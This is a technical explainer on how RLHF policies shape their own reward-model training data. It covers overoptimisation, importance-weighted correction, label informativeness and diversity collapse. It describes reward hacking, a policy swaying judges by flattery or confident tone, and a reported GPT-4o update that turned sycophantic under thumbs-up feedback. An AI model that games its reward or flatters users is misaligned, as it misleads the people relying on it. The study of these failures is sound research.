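# Reward models trained on data shaped by the policy they score

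## How does a policy come to shape the data that trains its reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as summarizing or giving advice. The model being trained is called the *policy*. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws its answer from that distribution. A second model, the *reward model*, gives each answer a score. It learns to score from examples in which a judge compared answers, and developers then train the policy to get higher scores.

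*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as one part of a longer "post-training" process, which now also includes training on tasks that a program can check. The policy usually writes the answers that the judges compare, so the reward model learns about quality from a sample the policy supplied. Training on the reward model's scores then changes the policy, which produces a different sample of answers.

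### One prompt through RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its standard form with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The team first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired contractors had written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This gave them a starting policy that could follow instructions.

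Suppose this policy receives the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and writes two answers. Answer A explains the scattering of sunlight in plain words, while answer B gives the same explanation in heavy jargon. A judge prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the judge's label make a *preference pair*. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor four to nine answers to rank, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

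To learn from such pairs, the reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. Most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, it predicts a 0.73 chance that a judge prefers A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The label is also relative. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and may still be wrong.

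The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats the other)

Here the loss is 0.31. It would have been 1.31 if the judge had chosen B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. The gradient with respect to the score difference is larger when the prediction was worse, with a size of 0.27 if the judge chose A and 0.73 if the judge chose B. Judges do not always agree, so no reward model can fit every label. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

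The judges then step aside. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model can be wrong, developers usually subtract a *KL penalty*, which holds the policy near a reference policy (most often the one it started from):

penalised reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference)

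The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, unrealistically, that A and B are the only possible answers, that the reference policy writes each half the time, and that β is 0.5. Lambert shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. That policy writes A 88% of the time. Its penalised reward is 1.5 − 0.28 = 1.22 for A and 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22 for B, so moving more probability to A would gain nothing. The KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers, is 0.33 nats.

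With a stronger penalty of β = 1, the policy would write A 73% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. Penalties used in practice can be much weaker. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set β to 0.0001 in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. With that value, the best policy in this example would practically never write B.

This single update changes the pairs a judge would see next. With β at 0.5, the share of pairs drawn from the policy that compare A with B falls from half to about one in five, and most of the others contain A twice.

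### Three channels of influence

In the example, the policy *writes* the answers that are judged. Researchers call data *on-policy* when the judged answers come from the current policy, and *off-policy* when they come from an earlier version or another model. On-policy data become off-policy as training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that in standard RLHF the data match the policy only at the first update. Practitioners often use "on-policy" more loosely. According to Lambert, they count preference data as on-policy if the answers come from the current family of models.

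Because the policy writes the responses, it also determines which ones are missing from the data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) observes that ordinary sampling in repeated RLHF relies entirely on the policy's own randomness. A judge will almost never see an excellent answer that the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing.

A policy also affects which prompts and answers people judge. In early work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted prompts phrased as instructions, but users seldom sent these to the original GPT-3, which was poor at following them. Contractors had to write the first batch. An early InstructGPT model, made available on a public test page, drew different prompts because it followed instructions better, and its users supplied most of the prompts for later training. The effect is more direct in a long conversation, where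 every prompt after the first contains the policy's earlier replies.

Automatic filters also affect which comparisons are labelled. One long-standing technique is to train several reward predictors and send judges the comparisons on which the predictors disagree most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) traces this technique to the original formulation of RLHF. The technique can save a good deal of labelling effort, but the resulting dataset is not a random sample.

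Finally, a policy can *sway* the judges, winning better verdicts without giving better answers, for example by flattering the reader or sounding more confident. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

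If the policy only writes answers and selects which ones are judged, every label can be accurate, but the data lacks labels for the answers nobody judged. Collecting those labels would help. If the policy sways the judges, however, the labels themselves are wrong, and collecting more from the same judges repeats the error.

### Four ways to arrange the data

How far each channel opens depends on when the judging happens and who does it.

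| Arrangement | Writing | Selecting | Swaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed dataset | The starting policy at most | Closed after collection | Closed after collection |
| Iterated RLHF | Open in every round | Partly open: developers often fix the prompts | Open if the judges are fallible |
| Feedback from users of a product | Open | Open: users choose what to ask and when to react | Open |
| A model grading its own answers | Open | Open where the model's scores pick the pairs | Open: judge and policy share their errors |

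With *one fixed dataset*, developers collect labels only once, and the policy need not have written any of the answers. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models whose developers took the preferred answers from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. When developers do train a reward model on a fixed dataset, it has to score answers unlike those it learned from as the policy changes. This can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

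Some methods are borderline cases. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), a preference model trains once on a fixed dataset. In each later round, the current policy writes several answers to every prompt, and the preference model picks the best and worst as a new training pair for the policy. The policy therefore shapes its own training data, but the preference model is never updated with new judgements.

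In *iterated RLHF*, judges label new answers from the updated policy, and developers use those labels to retrain the reward model. The idea is as old as RLHF for language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes a variant that keeps collecting samples and periodically retrains the reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely stop after one round. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds in a controlled setting. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a judge labelled the pairs, a new reward model trained on them, and the policy then trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. Developers must also decide whether to discard the old pairs, keep them all or keep a sample. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version that keeps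 every pair and adds one new pair between policy updates.

Wolf and colleagues used a *gold reward model* as the judge in their experiments. This larger reward model stands in for true human preferences, which makes the study cheap and repeatable and gives an exact measure of true quality. It also rules out the swaying channel, because the gold model's judgment counts as the truth whatever the policy does to earn it. Good results in such an experiment are therefore evidence about writing and selecting, but they don't show how the same procedure would fare with people who can be flattered.

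*Feedback from users of a deployed product* lets the policy shape the data through all three channels at once. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used conversations with each public release to build the next version. To avoid lopsided data, it capped each character at 3% of the conversations, required at least 10% of the samples to be opening turns, and removed pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis. User reactions were still noisy after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators. The team used only two predicted reactions, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, and only to help choose training examples.

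*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) relies on users more directly. It trains a reward model to predict whether an answer will receive a "love" reaction, and counts every answer without one as a negative example. A satisfied user who never clicks leaves the same record as an annoyed one. The paper also uses this reward model to forecast whether a new version of the policy will please users, so an error in the reward model can distort both the training and the check on it.

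The last arrangement is *a model grading its own answers*, or those of a closely related model. Much of its appeal is its low cost. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI label at less than a cent. He describes human labels as having high noise and low bias, and AI labels as having low noise and high bias. One known bias is that language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. The loop is almost closed in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), where the policy and the reward model take turns training, and from the second round both learn from data that their own fine-tuned predecessors generated. The method draws the reward model's training data from two sources, one of which is the original reward model's own labels. The policy got worse when only one source was used, so such a loop is evidently sensitive to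 its mix of data.

### Why fisheries offer evidence

Commercial fishing has an older version of the same problem. Boats record their *catch per unit effort*, or catch rate. For example, a trawler that lands 12 tonnes after 6 hours of trawling records 2 tonnes per hour. Managers cannot count the fish in the sea, so they treat a steady catch rate as a sign of a steady stock. But skippers go where they expect to find fish, so their records cover the places they chose, much as preference data cover the answers that a policy tends to write. Catch rates can therefore stay high while a stock shrinks. Fisheries scientists have spent decades testing corrections for this, and they can sometimes check the results against an *independent survey*, which measures fish at places and times set by a scientific design. The comparison fits writing and selecting closely but fits swaying poorly, because where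 a boat fishes doesn't affect how its scales weigh the catch.

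## Why does a reward model fail on answers unlike its training data?

As training changes a policy, its answers come to differ from those its reward model learned from. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between a model's training data and the data it has to handle *distribution shift*. It is a leading explanation for overoptimisation, and it suggests giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now, which requires no new comparisons.

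### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers had often noticed overoptimisation before 2022, but human labels were too expensive for careful measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each one and used the gold model to measure the policy's true quality during optimisation.

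They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β the later decline (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

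Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, since it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve true quality at a given distance. The team warned that the KL penalty result might depend on their training settings.

Random error in the scores cannot easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality itself. Picking high-scoring answers then still raises true quality, on average by half as much as it raises the score. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers leaving the reward model's training distribution. If longer answers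 are always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit.

Later measurements fit this account. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward model agreed with the gold model when ranking pairs of fresh answers from the current policy. As the KL divergence grew, agreement fell towards 50%, the rate expected by chance. Part of that drop may occur because a trained policy's answers can become more alike and so harder to rank.

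The same rise and fall appears in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%.

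More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Under this law, when the amount of data is what limits the gain, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%. They tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The law fit very well, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest reward model. The law also implies that developers should increase the allowed KL divergence only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

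### Why a low training error is not enough

A reward model that scores answers from 0 to 1 might be exactly right about 99% of the starting policy's answers but give a perfect 1 to the other 1%, which are worthless. Its average error on the training distribution would be only 0.01. Policy training favours high scores, so it could raise the share of worthless answers to half. The average error would then be 0.5, even though the reward model had not changed.

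Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved a general limit on this effect:

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution)

C measures *coverage*, or how well the training data represent what the policy now writes. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability in the training data. In the example, C is 5.02 and the root mean squared error is 0.1, so the limit is 5.02 × 0.1 = 0.502, just above the actual error of 0.5. C also grows when the prompts change, so a new mix of users can increase the reward model's error even if the policy stays the same.

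According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large *regret*, meaning that the policy's true reward is far below the best achievable. A low training error is therefore informative only with some assurance about which answers the policy will produce.

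Testing a reward model on outside data does not solve this problem. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test set for reward models, was much worse than accuracy on the prompts used for policy training at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy. Accuracy also has a limit unrelated to distribution shift. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy levels, a reward model at one level can improve the policy far more slowly than one at the other, because it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores.

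### Thin data and models that are too simple

A reward model can go wrong on rare answers because it has seen too few of them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the third answer. If it does, the best fit to the data puts the third answer infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on this reward model ends up with a true reward of zero. The reward model has a separate score for each answer, so it could represent the true rewards, and more comparisons would correct the error.

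*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* (Ackermann et al., 2025) concerns a failure that more comparisons of the same kind cannot correct. The failure arises when the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters exactly matches the true preferences.

Suppose answers have length 1, 2 or 3, and judges like length 2 best. The reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a constant a, so it can favor longer answers or shorter ones, but it cannot score answers of length 2 highest.

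| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Share after training with a penalty of β = 0.23 | 10% | 45% | 45% |

Most of the starting policy's informative pairs compare a short answer with a medium one, and the medium answer usually wins. With unlimited data, the best fit is therefore a = 0.35, which means the reward model scores longer answers higher. With a moderate KL penalty of β = 0.46, the trained policy writes medium answers 51% of the time, which raises the true reward from 0.45 to 0.51. At β = 0.23, the policy has moved further from where it started, and the true reward is back at 0.45. With still weaker penalties, long answers become dominant and the true reward falls towards zero. The reward model's score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so this small example reproduces the overoptimisation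 curve.

For the policy in the last row, most of the informative pairs compare a medium answer with a long one. The best fit to its answers is a = −0.35, or "shorter is better". Another million pairs from the starting policy would still give a = 0.35. If the reward model could give each length its own score, it would learn the same scores from either policy's answers (0 for short, 1 for medium and 0 for long).

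The study's general argument has the same structure. As the dataset grows, training finds the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the starting policy, π₁. But the policy update requires those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy, π. If the reward model is misspecified, the two sets of parameters generally differ as soon as the policy has moved, so the update moves the policy in a somewhat wrong direction, and neither more data nor longer training removes the error.

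### Deriving the importance weight

New labels on the current policy's answers would solve this problem, but collecting them is slow and expensive. *Importance weighting* reuses the old pairs instead. It estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by multiplying each sample's value by the sample's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second.

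For a preference pair, four things have to happen. The prompt comes up, the policy writes the winning answer, it writes the losing answer, and the judge prefers the winner. The probability of the whole record is the product of the four, so the weight is

w = [P(prompt) × π(winner) × π(loser) × P(judge prefers winner)] / [P(prompt) × π₁(winner) × π₁(loser) × P(judge prefers winner)]

The prompt's probability cancels, and so does the judge's, because the same two answers get the same verdict whichever policy wrote them. This leaves

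w = [π(winner) / π₁(winner)] × [π(loser) / π₁(loser)]

Developers can compute this without a judge, since both policies assign a probability to any text. The cancelling also shows a limit of the method, which changes how much a verdict counts but doesn't correct one that the policy won by flattery.

In the length example, a medium–long pair gets a weight of 4.5, because long answers have become 4.5 times as likely. A short–medium pair gets 0.22 and a short–long pair gets 1. With these weights, the old data yield a = −0.35, which is exactly the best fit for the current policy. Training against that reward model would move the policy back towards medium answers.

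### What large weights cost

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best fit for the current policy as the number of pairs N grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

4 × W × R + W × L × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ))

W is the largest weight a pair can have, and L is the largest possible loss on a pair. R measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows. Without distribution shift, the same formula holds with W = 1. Since W multiplies everything, keeping the last term as small as before requires W² times as many pairs. In the length example, the largest weight is 20, for a pair of two long answers, so this requires about 400 times as many pairs.

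W is far larger for real answers, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If training makes each token of a 106-token answer 10% likelier, the whole answer becomes about 24,000 times likelier. A pair of such answers gets a weight of about 600 million.

The theorem gives an upper limit, so the true figure might be smaller. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about exp(KL) samples are both sufficient and necessary in typical cases, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplied the samples. For pairs of independently written answers, that divergence is twice the figure for a single answer. The 2025 study had 278,496 pairs, or about exp(12.5), which by this rule could support a shift of about 6 nats per answer. In the experiments by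 Ono and colleagues, ordinary training reached its best true quality at around 100 nats, which would require exp(200) pairs.

Importance weighting may also be less effective for large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights matter early in training but that their effect fades if the network can fit all the training data. When a simple model can't fit every example, the weights influence which errors it makes, but a network that fits them all doesn't face that tradeoff. Developers often train reward models for only one pass over the data, which may preserve some of the weights' effect.

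### Does the correction work?

Ackermann and colleagues first tried unmodified weights on a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a reward model too small to fit the true reward. With ordinary training, performance improved and then got worse, while the corrected method came close to the best policy in three rounds. This is good evidence for the principle when the shift is small enough for the weights to remain usable.

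The language model experiments used a gold reward model as the judge and trained in stages. After every 100,000 training samples, the corrected method computed new weights for the original pairs, retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs, and continued training the policy. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and the win rate was the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. With the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia 1B and three random seeds, the win rate averaged 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% for the corrected method with three stages. The starting policy's win rate was 17.8%.

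The corrected method also won in all five other combinations of model and task, each with one seed. The margins ranged from about 3 points for chatbot answers to 28 points for summaries by Pythia 2.8B. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the gold model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure is therefore better than plain PPO in these experiments, but it is less clear whether the importance weights are the reason.

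The team kept the weights manageable by raising each to the power 0.001. If the current policy is exp(100) times more likely than the starting policy to write a pair of answers, the raw weight has 44 digits, but the flattened weight is exp(0.1), or about 1.1. The main experiments also replaced the denominator of the ratio with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability. This capped the weights at about 1.002, though a pair that had become exp(100) times less likely still got a weight of about 0.9. The team justified the power as roughly an average over tokens, but averaging over a pair of 106-token answers would require a power of about 0.005.

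If such mild weights caused the gain, stronger ones should change the result in some regular way. Without the mixture, the team tried powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, which gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, the pair in the example would get a weight of 20. The win rates show no trend with the strength of the correction, though these are single runs, so modest differences could be chance.

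The procedure also changed two other things at each new stage. It reset parts of the PPO algorithm, and it moved the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the latest one. A set of single-seed runs on the summarisation task tested these changes:

| Training method | Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Original | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | Original | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | Original | 67.5% |
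| Full method, two stages | Retrained with weights | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | Retrained with weights | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the full method. This change lets the policy get further from its starting point but leaves the reward model unchanged, so in this setting the original reward model was evidently still useful at distances that the original penalty had ruled out. Weakening the penalty also improved PPO, but not enough to match the full method.

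The remaining 4.2 points may come from the weights, from retraining the reward model at all, or from chance. A run that retrained the reward model at each stage on the same pairs, with every weight set to 1, would separate these possibilities, but the published comparisons do not include one.

In a follow-up, Ono and colleagues used the same task and Pythia 1B, but a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Ordinary training ended at a win rate of 21.0% and the corrected method at 57.6%. Ordinary training had peaked at 55.8% before true quality collapsed, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the collapse, which stopping at the right moment would also have done. A stable method is still valuable because developers have no gold model outside an experiment to show them when to stop. Ono and colleagues also found that developers can get this stability without changing the reward model.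 Their own method, which reduces or reverses policy updates that a small change in the reward model would flip, reached 60.0%. Adding the importance-weighted correction brought this to 62.3% in one run, a difference within the usual variation between seeds.

### Answers missing from the data

Importance weighting requires that the starting policy could have written every answer the current policy writes. Language models always meet this condition in theory because they give every text a probability above zero, but a finite dataset may still lack the answers that matter. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million times, there is a 57% chance that 278,496 pairs contain no example of it. If an example does appear, its weight may be enormous, and a single preference label, right or wrong, could dominate the fit.

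In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, each answer's quality is independent of every other's. The best estimate of the quality of an answer that nobody compared is therefore the overall average, so a policy gains nothing by moving towards that answer. Real reward models instead extrapolate from the answers in their training data, which makes them useful on new answers but also exploitable.

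Suppose the starting policy in the length example had written no long answers. Every informative pair would compare a short answer with a medium one, and a = 1 would fit these pairs perfectly. The reward model would have no detectable error, yet it would give the highest score to long answers, which are worthless. As the policy began to write long answers, developers would still get a = 1 however they reweighted the old pairs. A single batch of new labels that included long answers would reveal the mistake.

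## How much does a comparison reveal when the policy wrote both answers?

A new label helps only if the two answers differ in some way that affects the reward. If they are nearly identical, the judge has little basis for choosing between them, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels on such pairs can become noisy and expensive. *Fisher information*, a standard statistical measure, quantifies how much can be learned from one label.

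### The information in one label

Suppose the reward model represents each answer as a list of numerical features φ, such as accuracy and length, and computes the score as a weighted sum, w · φ. The last layer of a neural reward model works this way. For two answers A and B, the reward gap is w · Δ, where Δ = φ(A) − φ(B). The Bradley–Terry model converts this gap into p, the chance that a judge prefers A.

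Let y be 1 if the judge prefers A and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the weights is (y − p)Δ. Fisher information is the average of this gradient times its own transpose. Since the average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), this comes to

information = p(1 − p) × ΔΔᵀ

The outer product ΔΔᵀ is a table whose entry for features i and j is Δᵢ × Δⱼ. Information from separate comparisons adds up. With many labels, the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights.

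With a single feature and a true weight of 1, the reward gap equals the feature difference d, and the information is d² × p(1 − p).

| Reward gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.0099 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 238 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 228 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 1,126 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

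Pairs with a gap of 0.2 therefore require about 42 times as many labels as pairs with a gap of 2. Information peaks at a gap of about 2.4 and then falls, because the verdict becomes too predictable. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare a pair with a very large gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

If both answers share a trait, that trait's entry in Δ is zero, and so are its row and column in the table. Comparisons between confident-sounding answers therefore can't show whether judges like a confident tone, even if there are a million of them.

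The formula still seems to be a useful guide, even though it assumes fixed features and training a neural network changes them. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using two datasets and three language models. Two rules from classical experimental design, the branch of statistics that relies on this formula, gave some of the best and most stable results when applied to the last layer.

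### How a narrow policy starves the data

Suppose a policy writes answers of type A with probability q and of type B otherwise. Two independent answers differ in type with probability 2q(1 − q). The last column below assumes that judges prefer A 61% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.46.

| Share of type A | A-against-B comparisons in 10,000 random pairs | Chance that B wins at least half of them |
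|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | About 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 20 | About 21% |
| 99.99% | 2 | About 62% |

At 99%, the data are still enough to establish which type judges prefer, but at 99.99% they provide almost no evidence about it, even though the developers have paid for 10,000 labels.

A policy can reach such shares from a modest preference. The best policy for a given KL penalty multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that this amplifies even small reward gaps. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the starting policy writes each type half the time and the gap is 0.46, which corresponds to roughly a three-to-two split among judges. The best policy then writes type A 99% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.99%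 of the time at β = 0.05. Actual training may stop short of this optimum.

If A really is better, the policy loses little by dropping B, and comparing A answers with each other can still show which kinds of A are best. But if the reward model was wrong about B, or if users' wishes change, only comparisons that include B can correct the policy, and these have become rare.

Developers could ask the policy to write type B, but the policy may get worse at this as training goes on. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. With more training, the models failed more often to give the other side's answer when prompted to. In most of these failures, the models also could not identify which answer matched the requested side. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary training with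 many objectives may do less damage.

Random pairs are also a poor basis for judging the wider range of answers a policy might produce later. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe this with a quantity called *connectivity*. For any two candidate reward functions, they divide the disagreement on the compared pairs by the disagreement on the answers of interest. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio. When it is low, two reward functions can fit the labels almost equally well and still rank the answers of interest differently. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the squared error in reward gaps that is proportional to 1/connectivity.

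One of their simulations resembles data from an optimised policy. They drew the losing answers with probability proportional to exp(α × score), which is the formula for the best policy when the reference policy is uniform and β = 1/α. The winning answers came from the same distribution, tilted further towards high scores. Connectivity was low at extreme values of α, whether these favoured high or low scores. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy on a uniform test set, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

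The team also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

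SHP had the smallest reward gaps but outperformed both safety-focused datasets, plausibly because of its high connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish that relationship, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test used its own kind of data.

### How much variety does training remove?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its published training stages. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final models. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

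| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training removed a lot of variety from Instruct but little from Think, which had already lost most of its variety by learning to imitate only two other models. Vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more varied. Two answers may therefore be worded differently but make the same points, and a judge's label then mainly gives information about wording.

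Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from the narrowing among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. The narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss on a test of following formatting instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. But even losing bad answers harms a reward model, which needs examples of mistakes to keep scoring them low.

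Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that direct preference optimisation cut variety much more than supervised fine-tuning in two earlier OLMo models. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), also by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, the variety of Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries fell from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.21 after PPO and 0.24 after direct preference optimisation. When the supervised fine-tuning used news articles, variety had already fallen to 0.30 before preference training and stayed there afterwards.

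In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) attributes the largest drop in answer variety to supervised fine-tuning. Parikh asked models to name one member of a category, such as a tree, and measured the entropy of their answers, which is zero bits if the answer never changes. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, entropy fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.15 after direct preference optimisation and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. The policy that supplies answer pairs for a reward model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so its answers may already lack variety before preference labelling begins.

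The loss also varies widely between models. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and grouped those with similar wording. With the trained version of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. For those questions, any two of the ten answers are versions of the same answer. All ten fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with a trained Mistral model and 0.5% with Tulu 3. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found some models whose answers were too varied.

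Measures based on meaning can exaggerate how similar answers are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined claims that different models give similar answers and found that much of the measured similarity comes from the models answering the same prompt. This is less of a problem for the Olmo 3 results, which compare answers to the same prompts before and after training.

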